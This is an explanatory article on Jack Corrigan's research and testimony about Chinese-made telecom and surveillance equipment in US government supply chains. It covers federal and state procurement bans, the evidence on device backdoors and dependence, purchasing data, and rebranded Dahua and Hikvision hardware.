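# Jack Corrigan on Chinese-made technology in US government and infrastructure supply chains

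## Jack Corrigan's work and the US rules it examines

Since 2018 the US government has made a series of rules to keep technology from certain Chinese companies out of American networks. The best known bars federal agencies from buying the products of five firms: Huawei and ZTE, which make telecommunications equipment and smartphones; Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras; and Hytera, which makes two-way radios. Officials fear that Chinese intelligence could use these products to spy on or disrupt American networks, perhaps through a backdoor (a hidden way into a device or program that someone put there on purpose). The products are still common in the United States, and Jack Corrigan, a policy researcher, has tried to explain why.

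Corrigan (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said there was no evidence that the equipment was widely used inside the federal government. It is common among private companies, which like the price, and among state and local governments, at least 1,681 of which bought some between 2015 and 2021. A good part of the explanation is therefore legal, and depends on which buyers each federal rule binds.

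### Corrigan, his co-authors and their publications

Corrigan has degrees in journalism and economics from Northwestern University and covered federal technology and cybersecurity policy as a reporter for the news site Nextgov. He then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, where he was a research analyst in 2022 and a senior research analyst by early 2024. CSET now lists him as a non-resident fellow. Chinese equipment was a secondary topic in his work there. His profile lists his focus as competition policy and the US innovation ecosystem, and much of his later writing is about cloud computing, antitrust and the AI market.

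Nearly all of Corrigan's evidence and argument on this subject is in two works. *Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), the longer of the two, is a CSET report from October 2022 that reviews the federal and state rules and uses purchasing records to examine what state and local governments had bought. The other is his testimony of February 1, 2024, to a commission that advises Congress on China. Corrigan and Kratsios also drew on the report for an opinion article in *Foreign Policy*, published on November 1, 2022, according to CSET's *U.S. State and Local Governments Still Buy Banned Chinese Tech* (2022). He discussed the security risks on GovCIO's *CyberCast* as well. In January 2025, he and Sam Bresnick wrote in *Newsweek* about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model had matched leading American ones. A month later, GZERO Media quoted him in an article about whether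 DeepSeek was the next national security threat.

Corrigan's co-authors on the 2022 report were Sergio Fontanez, then an associate at the law firm Holland & Knight, and Michael Kratsios, then managing director of the AI company Scale AI. Kratsios had earlier served as the fourth chief technology officer of the United States and as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, identified him in July as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, gave him the same post in November, along with the title of Assistant to the President. He therefore helped write the report between two periods at the White House, which is relevant because the report urges federal officials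 to use their powers, although none of the powers described below belongs to the office he now runs.

### What the older controls missed

The US government calls the hardware, software and services at issue "information and communications technology and services", or ICTS. When it began acting against Huawei and the others, it could already regulate exports and foreign purchases of American companies. But according to Corrigan and colleagues, it had no mechanism for controlling imported goods and services.

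The word "blacklist" is used for several different lists, so it is easy to confuse what each one restricts. The Commerce Department's Entity List generally prohibits Americans from exporting to the firms on it, so an American chipmaker cannot freely supply a listed camera company. A school district that buys cameras from the same company breaks no Entity List rule, because it is buying from the company, not exporting to it. Investment screening doesn't cover such purchases either. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments in American companies, and handled an average of 152 cases a year between 2008 and 2020. A firm that only sells routers to Americans has made no investment for the committee to review.

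The Treasury Department's sanctions come closest to a ban on purchases. Once Treasury makes a company a "specially designated national", no American person, business or government may deal with it, including by buying its products. The list held 155 Chinese entities in October 2022, according to a footnote by Corrigan and colleagues, but none of the five firms that federal agencies may not buy from. Taken literally, then, the claim that no mechanism existed is a little too strong, because Washington could have stopped the purchases by sanctioning these companies. But such sanctions cut off all business with a firm and can't be limited to one product or one kind of buyer.

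Earlier, narrower measures each dealt with a single department or supplier. In 2006, the State Department stopped using computers from the Chinese maker Lenovo on classified networks. In late 2017, Congress barred the Defense Department from using Huawei and ZTE technology in certain critical systems, including missile defense and nuclear command. Congress also told federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity firm.

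Corrigan calls the measures that followed procurement bans, meaning rules that stop an organization from buying or using named technology, or from dealing with named suppliers. He also uses the term for laws that let officials impose such rules later. Technology that falls under a ban is "covered". The 2022 report defines covered ICTS as foreign companies' products and services that federal agencies "and other U.S. entities are restricted from buying". Under that definition, a town government can legally buy a camera that is covered for a federal agency.

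### Section 889

Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018 as part of the defense authorization act for the 2019 fiscal year. Its three prohibitions did not all take effect at the same time.

Part A covers what the government itself acquires. Since August 13, 2019, according to the official acquisition page *Section 889 Policies*, agencies may not procure or obtain anything that uses covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component of any system", or as critical technology within one. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2020) describes this as a ban on "buying and using", and Corrigan and colleagues use much the same words. The operative text is narrower. It covers procuring, obtaining, and extending or renewing contracts, but does not require agencies to remove equipment they already owned.

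Part B concerns the contractor's own networks. Since August 13, 2020, agencies may not sign, extend or renew a contract with a company that uses covered equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. For example, a furniture maker whose head office runs on Huawei networking gear could lose its federal customers. Waivers let the Defense Department and the US Agency for International Development keep working with such vendors until September 30, 2022. The Defense Department's waiver was for "low risk" supplies such as food, transportation and medical care.

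The remaining prohibition stops agencies from awarding grants or loans for the purchase of covered equipment. It took effect at the same time as Part B, as LexBlog's *Section 889 update first wave of acquisition prohibitions take effect* (2019) had reported it would. The prohibition applies only to federal money, so a university may not spend a federal grant on Hikvision cameras for a secure facility, but Section 889 does not stop it from buying the same cameras with tuition fees unless it is also a federal contractor.

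The interim rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2019–05; Introduction* (2019) defines covered equipment differently for the five Chinese companies it names. Telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE is covered whatever its use. Equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua is covered when it is used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or some other national security purpose. The rule also covers services that these companies provide or that rely on their equipment. The Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI, can add any supplier reasonably believed to have ties to the Chinese government.

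The definition also depends on who produced a device, and it includes subsidiaries and affiliates. This matters for rebranded, or white-label, equipment, which one company makes and another sells under its own name. Dahua makes cameras for dozens of other vendors, and the law still treats those cameras as Dahua's.

The rule applies very widely. The government awarded contracts to an average of 95,223 different entities in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, about 73 percent of them small. The rule makes no exception for small purchases or off-the-shelf goods. Bidders must state whether their offer includes covered equipment, and contractors and subcontractors that find some later must report it. An agency head can grant a one-time waiver of up to two years, and the Director of National Intelligence can grant other waivers.

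### Powers that need an order

Section 889 bans named companies directly. Two other measures instead let officials impose bans, and prohibit nothing specific until an official does so.

Title 2 of the SECURE Technology Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, lets an individual agency withhold a contract from a vendor that poses a supply chain risk, roughly the risk that someone could tamper with a product to spy on or disrupt whatever depends on it. It also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), an interagency body that gathers and shares information on such risks. The council can recommend an exclusion order, which stops future purchases, or a removal order, which makes agencies take out what they have already installed. The Director of National Intelligence makes the final decision for the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department,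 and the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies.

Before any of this, the council has to explain its reasoning and let the supplier respond. This requirement followed a lawsuit in which Kaspersky challenged a Homeland Security ban on its products, arguing among other things that the department had given it no chance to defend itself first.

The ICTS rule goes much further. It grew out of an executive order of May 2019, and an interim version appeared in January 2021. Under it the Commerce Department can block or unwind a transaction that involves a "foreign adversary" and poses an "undue or unacceptable risk" to national security. In 2022 the adversaries were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. "Transaction" has a generous meaning here: acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using the technology all count. The interim version listed six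 fields:

- critical infrastructure
- networking systems
- widely used systems that host personal data
- widely used digital applications
- widely used surveillance and monitoring systems
- emerging technology such as AI

The rule applies to every person, business and government under US jurisdiction. It is thus the one power on this list that could reach a county sheriff and a supermarket chain in the same order. (The bureau that runs it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also keeps the Entity List, which does nothing to prevent confusion between the two.)

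### The FCC's two levers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, works through money and through product approval.

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020 restricts the use of FCC funds. It requires the FCC to keep a Covered List of suppliers and equipment that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In September 2022 the list had ten companies: the five Section 889 firms, four other Chinese telecommunications companies and Kaspersky. Corrigan and colleagues write in one place that nobody may spend FCC funds on technology from the list, and in another that recipients of FCC funds may not buy it at all. The first is the safer reading, and it would let a phone company buy listed technology with its other income. The act also set up a "rip and replace" program, which uses public money to cover the cost for small telecom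 providers, those with fewer than two million customers, to remove equipment they have already installed and buy a trusted substitute. The program began with Huawei and ZTE equipment.

Product approval is the stronger tool. Almost any device that emits a radio signal, from a phone to a Bluetooth headset, needs an FCC equipment authorization before anyone can sell it in the United States. In November 2022 the commission voted to refuse new authorizations for equipment from the five Section 889 firms. This restricts buyers indirectly by keeping products off the market, so it affects public and private customers alike. But as Corrigan told the commission in 2024, models that already had approval stayed legal to buy and sell.

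| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Part A | Bans acquiring covered equipment | Federal agencies | August 2019 |
| Section 889, Part B | Bans contracts with companies that use it | Federal agencies, and through them contractors | August 2020 |
| Section 889, grants and loans | Bans federal grants and loans for buying it | Federal agencies, and recipients when spending that money | August 2020 |
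| FASC | Can recommend orders to exclude or remove technology | Federal agencies, once an official issues an order | Law of December 2018 |
| ICTS rule | Lets Commerce block or unwind transactions | Anyone under US jurisdiction, once Commerce acts | Executive order of May 2019 |
| FCC Covered List | Restricts purchases with FCC funds | Recipients of FCC funds | Law of 2020 |
| FCC equipment authorization | Refuses approval to new products from the five firms | Manufacturers and sellers, and so all buyers | November 2022 |

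In 2021, a county government could legally buy Hikvision cameras for its offices if it paid from its own budget, held no federal contracts and was in a state without its own ban. Neither Section 889 nor the Covered List prohibited such a purchase, and the FASC's orders would not have applied to the county. The ICTS rule could have applied, but only if Commerce had acted. Even after the FCC's vote, the county could still have bought a model that the FCC had approved earlier. Corrigan told the commission that the state and local purchases he had counted were "by and large" legal.

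## What harm Chinese-made technology could do, and how strong the evidence is

Corrigan and colleagues describe three ways in which foreign technology could harm the United States. The first is through a backdoor in the equipment. The second is through the technicians who install, update and repair it. They often have wide access to a customer's network, and a foreign government could recruit or pressure one of them even if the equipment itself is sound. The third is economic. If Americans buy most of their cameras or phone-network equipment from Chinese companies, they depend on a rival country for it, even if no one tampers with it.

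Most supporters of procurement bans have argued from backdoors, and most of the evidence Corrigan cites is about them too.

### Whether Beijing could order a backdoor

The backdoor argument is that Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services, so the services could tell a company to build hidden access into its products. Once a customer connected such a product to a network, the services could use that access to enter the network.

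The law usually cited is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which every organization and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". That duty is broad, but the quoted passage doesn't mention products, so it takes an inference to conclude that the duty to cooperate could include an order to plant a backdoor. Corrigan and his colleagues attribute this inference to US policymakers and don't argue for it at any length themselves. In 2012, five years before the law, the House intelligence committee had already warned that Huawei and ZTE gave Chinese intelligence "a wealth of opportunities" to insert malicious components.

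Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who testified on the same panel as Corrigan in 2024, puts much more weight on Chinese law. She had earlier carried out the duties of the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the ICTS rule. In *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, Nikakhtar (2024) wrote that Chinese companies must serve the state, hand over data and technical information on request, and disregard foreign laws such as US sanctions. In the question period, she added that the government may not need to give an order, because companies in China need licenses and permits, and officials considering an application can ask what the company has done for the Communist Party.

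This is a better argument than the wording of the statute, since it identifies a reason for companies to cooperate that doesn't depend on how the law is interpreted. Such cooperation would also leave no order for an investigator to find. But the argument only concerns what a company would do if the government wanted something. Only evidence about the products or about actual operations can settle whether the government has wanted backdoors in cameras and routers, and got them.

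### What investigators have found

The closest thing to a documented operation is the alleged spying at the African Union's headquarters. In 2022, Corrigan and colleagues wrote that Chinese spies had taken data from the headquarters for years and that the operation "implicated" Huawei equipment. In 2024, Corrigan said only that the Chinese Communist Party "was accused" of using Huawei equipment to spy there, though he still introduced the case as evidence that China had used its technology for spying abroad. He cited a Voice of America article about the African Union renewing its alliance with Huawei after the allegations. The case is relevant because it concerns an alleged theft and not just an opportunity for one. However, neither work explains how the spies got in, and they could have taken the data with a stolen password, without using a backdoor in Huawei equipment.

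The second case is an FBI investigation of Huawei equipment near American military bases, which CNN reported in July 2022. Investigators found the equipment "capable of capturing and disrupting highly restricted Defense Department communications", including some about nuclear weapons. Corrigan's 2024 testimony notes, as the 2022 report does not, that the investigators disclosed no evidence that this had ever happened. The finding may not involve a backdoor either. Cell-tower equipment is built to receive and transmit radio signals, so some of it might be able to intercept or jam nearby communications using only its normal functions if a hostile party controlled it.

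Security researchers have also found flaws in products from Huawei, Hikvision and others. Corrigan and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether these are "backdoors installed at the government's behest or run-of-the-mill software bugs". A password buried in a camera's software might be a shortcut that a programmer forgot to delete or something an intelligence officer asked for, and the code would look the same in both cases.

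A footnote a few pages later says more definitely that "backdoors have indeed been uncovered" in products from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and other companies, although there is no public proof that the Chinese government used them. The two passages are hard to reconcile if a backdoor is by definition deliberate. Perhaps the best reading is that engineers sometimes build in hidden access on purpose, for instance for maintenance, and that nobody outside knows whether the government was involved. One of the three news reports cited in the footnote is weaker evidence about the products than the others, since its headline reports what US officials say Huawei can do.

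Peter Dohr, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2019 audit of Huawei in CSIS's *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*. The cybersecurity firm Finite State examined Huawei's firmware, the software built into its devices, and frequently found backdoor-like flaws that would let an attacker control a device remotely. It found nothing similar in network equipment from Western competitors. Every manufacturer ships bugs, so this comparison is more useful than a list of Huawei's flaws alone. But either careless engineering or a government order could explain the findings.

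The evidence for Dohr's other main case is weaker. Investigative reporters claimed that Chinese operatives had hidden microscopic backdoors in server circuit boards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro and the alleged targets firmly denied it. Dohr accepts that there is some doubt, but argues that American firms are vulnerable to such tampering even if the claim is false. That may be right, but then the argument doesn't depend on this case.

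More recently, Rob Joyce, a former acting homeland security adviser, wrote that engineers at American solar farms had found "kill switches" in Chinese-made solar parts during a security check (*China's tech invasion is a national emergency*, Washington Examiner, 2025). His account is second-hand, and he didn't identify the engineers, the manufacturer or the model, or explain how the engineers knew what the mechanism was for. That explanation matters because solar equipment often has some form of remote control for maintenance and for keeping the grid stable. An undocumented radio that took commands from China would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than a shutdown function. Joyce's account is a reason to inspect the equipment, but it doesn't establish that anyone planned to sabotage the grid. He also wrote that a Treasury Department investigation had confirmed that payment terminals from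 the Chinese company PAX sent encrypted data to unknown third parties. That would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show who received the data.

Nikakhtar was much less tentative than Corrigan. Her written testimony states as a fact that the Chinese hardware Americans use contains backdoors, whereas Corrigan said in a podcast interview excerpted by CSET that equipment from certain Chinese companies "may contain backdoors or other vulnerabilities". For phone networks, at least, she offered no stronger cases than he did. She relied on the same FBI investigation, through the same CNN story, and wrote that Huawei equipment near military sites "may already be obtaining" sensitive information. When a commissioner asked about Alipay and other Chinese apps, she said she hadn't done the forensic work to see whether misuse was happening, but her advice was to "assume that it's happening and get on with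 it".

For a missile base that is probably good advice, since a mistake could do enormous harm and the base can afford a different supplier. But it is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, and following it doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Based on the public evidence, "may contain" is the more accurate description.

### Break-ins through American products

Chinese hackers often don't need Chinese-made products to break into US government systems. In early 2021, they broke into local governments through flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which runs organizations' email. Between May 2021 and February 2022, a state-sponsored Chinese group breached the networks of at least six US state governments. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a flaw in Microsoft Outlook to read email accounts at the State and Commerce departments and dozens of other organizations. Corrigan cited the 2023 case in his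 testimony to argue that Chinese-made equipment is only one of the ways hackers can get in.

Corrigan and colleagues also explain why a government might prefer other methods to planting backdoors. Exploiting an existing flaw is often easier than arranging for a factory to plant one. It also carries less commercial risk, because a company caught building backdoors would face a backlash around the world.

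None of this makes the equipment safe. The evidence that China wants access to American networks is much better than the evidence of backdoors. Nikakhtar quoted Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, who told Congress in January 2024 that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves in civilian infrastructure to "cause real-world harm". If someone discovers a security hole, Microsoft has every reason to close it, but a manufacturer under pressure from Beijing might leave it open or add a new one in the next software update. Still, the Microsoft cases undermine the idea that removing Chinese equipment makes a network secure. At the hearing, Corrigan recommended strong passwords and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, as a much cheaper way to reduce some of the same risk. The exchange is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's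 *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024).

In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Bulelani Jili (2026) objects to the American habit of presenting Chinese technology as an "exceptional threat". He argues that many governments in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South see these warnings as geopolitical and hypocritical, because Western companies and security agencies have long taken part in the same trade in surveillance and hacking tools. One of his examples is Pegasus, the spyware sold by NSO Group. Jili still says governments should take the concerns about cybersecurity and dependence seriously.

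He is criticizing US diplomacy toward other countries, so his objection applies only partly to Corrigan, who writes about what Americans should buy. The US government can reasonably worry more about a supplier that answers to Beijing than one that answers to Washington, while Kenya's government has less reason to rank them that way. But his broader point, that insecure and intrusive technology comes from many countries, is close to the one Corrigan made with the Microsoft breach.

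### How much the location matters

Corrigan told the commission that the risk was "highly context dependent". A compromised device on a military base's network is a very different problem from the same device at an elementary school in rural Illinois, and he complained that discussions had largely ignored the difference. When a commissioner asked where to start, he said somewhere between a local parks department and a nuclear power plant, and added that regulators and security officials would know better than he did.

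In their 2022 report, Corrigan and colleagues argue that the large number of state and local buyers of covered equipment should worry people more than the modest sum they spent. They write that each piece of equipment is a potential entry point to a network "regardless of its cost", and that hackers who control a cheap component can sometimes "leapfrog" from it to more important systems.

These claims are partly compatible. A camera's price has little bearing on whether an attacker can get in through it, but its location greatly affects what the attacker would find. The 2022 report also accepts that a product may be dangerous in one use and safe in another. But "each piece" is too strong, because the purchases it refers to include handheld radios, and a radio that never connects to a computer network isn't an entry point to one. Similarly, a camera on its own isolated network is much less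 useful to a hacker than one that shares a network with payroll records.

Equipment in rural areas can also do harm. The Huawei equipment in the FBI's investigation worried officials because it was near military bases, regardless of who owned it. The risk from a cell tower depends on what signals are in range, while the risk from a school camera depends on what else is on the network. Corrigan's contrast between the base and the school is a good one because of these details, not because schools are unimportant.

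Corrigan said this wasn't an argument against bans as such. "I think that they are warranted in these situations", he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, but he asked it to consider the cost to whoever has to comply. He also said that many state and local officials saw foreign technology as a fairly abstract risk and were spending their limited security budgets on defending against ransomware, in which criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment. Commissioner Randall Schriver replied that if people found the risks abstract, the commission needed to hold more hearings like this one. The officials' view seems understandable, given how little the government has published about specific products.

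### Compromised maintenance staff

A technician who is there to replace a part or install an upgrade can also install malicious software or copy files. Corrigan and colleagues devote one paragraph to this risk in their 2022 report and give no example of a Chinese company's technician doing this in the United States. In 2024, Corrigan listed only two categories of risk, cybersecurity and economic, and no longer mentioned maintenance staff.

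He may have dropped it too quickly. Nikakhtar says that US wireless companies very commonly hire outside firms to install and run their networks, and that some of these firms are subject to the jurisdiction of foreign countries of concern. Senators Edward Markey and Ron Wyden wrote to the FCC about this in 2021. Jili also links to a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on political opponents. The technicians were reportedly working for those governments and not for Beijing, so this isn't an example of the danger Corrigan described, but it does show how much a supplier's staff may be able to do. Banning devices would not remove the risk, because a compromised technician can do the same things with American equipment.

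### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Dependence on Chinese-made technology is a danger even if the technology contains no hidden code, and Corrigan explains it mostly by prices. Chinese industrial policy helped certain companies expand abroad and charge less than competitors in the United States and allied countries. Buyers with little money, such as rural school districts, chose the cheaper product, sometimes because they could not otherwise afford cameras. Those sales helped the Chinese companies keep their position and made it harder for competitors to reach the scale of production at which their own prices might fall, so later buyers faced the same choice.

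Market figures are good evidence of dependence on Chinese technology. In 2018 Huawei was the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment and the second-largest maker of smartphones. Hikvision and Dahua were still the two largest surveillance equipment companies by revenue when Corrigan testified, more than five years after Congress passed Section 889. The evidence of harm is weaker. Corrigan warns that the United States and its allies may have to rely on their main geopolitical competitor for key technologies, but he gives no case in which Beijing withheld cameras or network equipment to get its way.

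He told the commission that US policy had focused "almost exclusively" on cybersecurity and had done little about this. A procurement ban can stop an agency from buying a Hikvision camera, but it doesn't make other cameras cheaper. Nikakhtar thought a broad enough ban would create demand for alternatives. She called their shortage a "chicken or egg problem", because competitors can't enter a market while low-cost Chinese goods fill it. A ban might work eventually, but until then the school district still has to pay more or go without.

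Corrigan agreed that the lack of other suppliers was "a huge part of the problem", though he said the subject was a bit outside his expertise. Commissioner Jacob Helberg then asked the panel whether reliance on Chinese supply chains left the country open to backdoors, and whether Congress should encourage technology companies to move production out of China. The other two witnesses said yes to both. Corrigan said only that the executive branch should look to bring technology supply chains back to the United States.

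Jili describes how governments can come to depend on Chinese suppliers for reasons beyond price. After Al-Shabaab gunmen killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate Mall in 2013, Kenya's government wanted a quick and visible response. Huawei offered its Safe City surveillance system, with financing from the Export-Import Bank of China. Because such offers combine the loan, equipment, installation, training and maintenance, they are convenient to accept, but switching suppliers later is awkward. Jili adds that there is limited evidence that these systems have meaningfully reduced crime or terrorism. An American school district that buys a few cameras from a local dealer is much less tied to its supplier, and could switch at the next purchase if it had the money.

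### Apps and personal data

Corrigan's work on this subject is mostly about hardware. He has said much less about Chinese apps, which raise a different worry. The company behind an app can openly collect personal data from people who chose to install it, and the Chinese government can then demand that data.

In early 2023, when many states were banning TikTok from government devices, Corrigan told a webinar that such bans might bring only a "marginal benefit" to privacy. Route Fifty's *States should follow feds in Chinese tech bans* reported his reason, which was that China can already get a lot of personal data online. Another witness at the 2024 hearing, Ivan Tsarynny, chief executive of the data security company Feroot, gave this some support. He was far more worried about TikTok than Corrigan was, but he confirmed that American data brokers can sell detailed personal information to Chinese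 buyers or anyone else. The argument is weaker for information that isn't for sale, such as what a particular official types into a phone. When Helberg asked the panel to endorse a ban on Chinese social media companies, Corrigan declined to comment, saying the question was outside his expertise.

His remarks on DeepSeek in early 2025 were about China's progress in AI rather than data. In GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, he said "Necessity is the mother of invention", meaning that American limits on chip exports had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. According to CSET's *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk?*, he and Sam Bresnick similarly argued in *Newsweek* that Washington could restrict Chinese developers' access to hardware but not their inventiveness, and that China was closer to the United States in AI than people had thought.

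*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, alleged that the DeepSeek app sent users' data to China. TIME reported that some privacy experts thought the app's data collection was no worse than that of American competitors. The committee's allegation applies to the app, which connects to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek also let anyone download the R1 model, and Microsoft and Amazon soon offered it through their cloud services. A company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to DeepSeek, so a rule aimed at data collection would have to treat the app and the model differently.

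## What state and local governments bought, and why bans missed it

How much these risks matter depends on how much of the equipment Americans have installed, and where. Corrigan and colleagues tried to measure part of this by searching purchasing records for the words Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. The records came from GovSpend, a company that tracks federal, state and local procurement.

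The search returned 10,028 line items, a line item being one entry on an order. The authors went through them by hand and dropped 2,170, mostly because the item was a camera bracket, a charger, a phone case or something else that Section 889 doesn't cover. They then grouped the rest by buyer and purchase-order number, so that an order for six cameras and a recorder counted once. This left 5,680 purchases by 1,681 public bodies between 2015 and 2021, worth about $45.2 million at retail prices. (The appendix gives 7,868 lines after the review, ten more than the subtraction allows, but an error that small doesn't affect the findings.)

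| Buyers | Public bodies | Purchases | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools | 938 | 3,693 | $20.3 million |
| Local governments | 482 | 1,171 | $6.4 million |
| State universities and colleges | 161 | 590 | $17.2 million |
| State governments | 49 | 124 | $0.6 million |
| Utilities, hospitals, transit and courts | 51 | 102 | $0.6 million |

Schools, colleges and universities made about three quarters of the purchases. About half of the buyers (858) appear in the records only once, and 87 percent made five purchases or fewer. Nine buyers, eight of them in education, made more than a third of all the purchases. They mostly bought ordinary things: dome cameras, video recorders, two-way radios, routers, mobile hotspots and projectors.

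The spending is even more lopsided. One mid-size public university in Michigan spent about $15.1 million, a third of the total, on Huawei cellular network equipment and support. Two Arkansas school districts each paid over $1 million for Hikvision surveillance systems. Excluding the Michigan university, public bodies spent an average of about $18,000 each over seven years.

The authors suggest several reasons why schools bought so much. Schools have many buildings, and each one needs cameras and a network. Their purchasing officials may know less about security and so choose mainly on price. Schools may also publish more detail about what they buy, because agencies with more security expertise avoid disclosing what is on their networks. If so, the three-quarters figure partly reflects schools' fuller reporting, and other agencies may have bought more than the table shows.

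### What the purchasing records can't show

About 40 percent of the purchases date from 2015 to 2017, before Section 889 existed. Nearly all the later purchases were legal too.

Recorded purchases rose from 510 in 2015 to 1,139 in 2018, the year Congress passed the law, and then fell to 632 in 2021. The law doesn't explain the timing of this drop very well. Purchases fell by only about 10 percent in 2019, then by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools, the largest group of buyers, and stayed level in 2021. The law may still have contributed. The ban on contractors using the equipment began in August 2020, for example, so a university with federal contracts had a new reason to stop buying it. The records don't show how much each cause contributed, and Corrigan and colleagues say only that purchases fell after the law passed.

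The count of buyers is almost certainly too low. GovSpend doesn't collect records from every public body, and the documents it collects sometimes omit details. A search for brand names also misses a Dahua camera with another company's logo, or a Huawei chip inside another company's recorder. The authors left out purchases from subsidiaries such as Lorex, a Canadian camera brand that Dahua bought in 2018. In his 2024 testimony, Corrigan called the count a low-end estimate and said the real number was "likely much higher". He didn't say how much higher, and the data aren't enough to work it out. Still, the 2022 report's introduction overstates the count by referring to "thousands" of state and local bodies, since the authors counted 1,681.

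But the count may overstate the risk. Section 889 covers Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment only for security-related uses, and the authors' examples of purchases they removed from the count are accessories and repairs. They may therefore have counted equipment that a federal agency could legally have bought, such as radios for its gardeners. A purchase record also doesn't show whether anyone connected the device to a network or still uses it. The authors didn't trace a breach to any of the purchases.

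The data also end in 2021. In Axios' *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings*, Corrigan said there was no indication that the purchases had stopped. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, was still citing the CSET figures in April 2025.

### One camera under five state laws

In October 2022, only five states had rules against buying such equipment on national security grounds. Suppose a state agency in each of them orders a Hikvision camera for its office from a local American distributor with no Chinese owners.

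The sale is legal in Texas because the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021 doesn't cover the distributor. The act stops state agencies from awarding critical infrastructure contracts to companies that are headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or controlled by those countries' governments or citizens. Corrigan and colleagues write that buying the same camera directly from Hikvision would be illegal. But by their description of the act, that would be true only if the camera was part of critical infrastructure, such as an electric grid or a communications system.

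The sale is legal in Georgia too. A May 2022 law bars companies "owned or operated" by the Chinese government from bidding on state contracts, and a company that lies about its ownership faces a fine of at least $250,000. But the distributor can truthfully certify that the Chinese government doesn't own it. It's unclear whether the law would stop even Hikvision from bidding, because "owned or operated" could mean only state-owned enterprises or a much longer list of companies. Corrigan called the ban too broad and vague in the webinar that Route Fifty covered. By then the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, had published a model bill based on Georgia's law.

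Two Louisiana laws, from 2020 and 2021, bar state agencies and publicly funded schools and universities from buying anything Section 889 covers, whoever the seller is. A 2019 directive from Vermont's chief information officer prohibits equipment from the five Section 889 companies and Kaspersky. It also required state agencies to look for such equipment on their networks and begin phasing it out within 90 days, but provided no money for replacements. In Florida, a September 2022 executive order stops state agencies from buying or using anything the federal government has restricted, so the state's list changes whenever the federal one does.

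Texas and Georgia wrote rules about the seller, while the other three wrote rules about the product. In the vast majority of the recorded purchases, the buyer dealt with a distributor rather than the Chinese manufacturer, so a rule about sellers still allows the usual way of buying the equipment. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that a ban must target the product if the goal is to keep the equipment out, and their example supports this.

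Rules about sellers can still address the danger of compromised maintenance staff, which product bans can't. The Texas act also forbids private companies to make agreements that would give firms linked to the four countries direct or remote access to critical infrastructure. A state could reasonably want both kinds of rule.

Even a well-worded rule can miss most of the buyers. Vermont's directive and Florida's order apply to state agencies, but state governments made only 124 of the 5,680 recorded purchases, and state universities made another 590. A rule covering state governments and universities in every state would have missed about seven in eight purchases. Of the five states, only Louisiana had a product ban that also covered public schools. According to Axios' *Colorado state and local governments buying banned Chinese tech* (2022), the Colorado governor's technology office prohibited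 its own contractors from using the five companies' goods but had no authority over what local communities bought. Corrigan and colleagues searched briefly for local restrictions and found only one, in the city of Suffolk, Virginia.

Vermont was the only state with no recorded purchases. Its directive may not be the reason, because the records also show none before 2019, when the directive didn't exist. Vermont is a small state, and GovSpend may have few of its records.

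### Equipment sold under another name

A ban on a product works only if the buyer can tell who made it. The Intercept (2021), working with the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, reported that after the federal ban, the Army, Navy, Air Force, Department of Veterans Affairs and Office of the Secretary of Defense bought Dahua or Hikvision hardware sold under other brands. IPVM identified the hardware by comparing it with the Chinese companies' own models, and in some cases by taking cameras apart.

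Lorex cameras bought for the Air Force in May 2020 matched a Dahua model down to the placement of the screws. Lorex objected to the word "rebranding", saying that it specified and designed products that other companies manufactured. This distinction makes little difference under Section 889, which covers equipment from Dahua and its subsidiaries.

The Army bought a video recorder to store footage of fish at a project near Walla Walla, Washington. The team noted that neither the brand, Amcrest, nor the seller was on the list of prohibited companies. IPVM concluded that the recorder was a Dahua model with a modified front panel. The staff had made the obvious check and still bought the wrong thing, although Amcrest told The Intercept that its products didn't comply with the ban, so asking the company might have been enough. (A recorder full of fish videos is also a good example of Corrigan's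 point that the danger depends on the setting.)

Components are even harder to spot. When IPVM opened a camera from Honeywell, a major American defense contractor, it found a processor made by Huawei.

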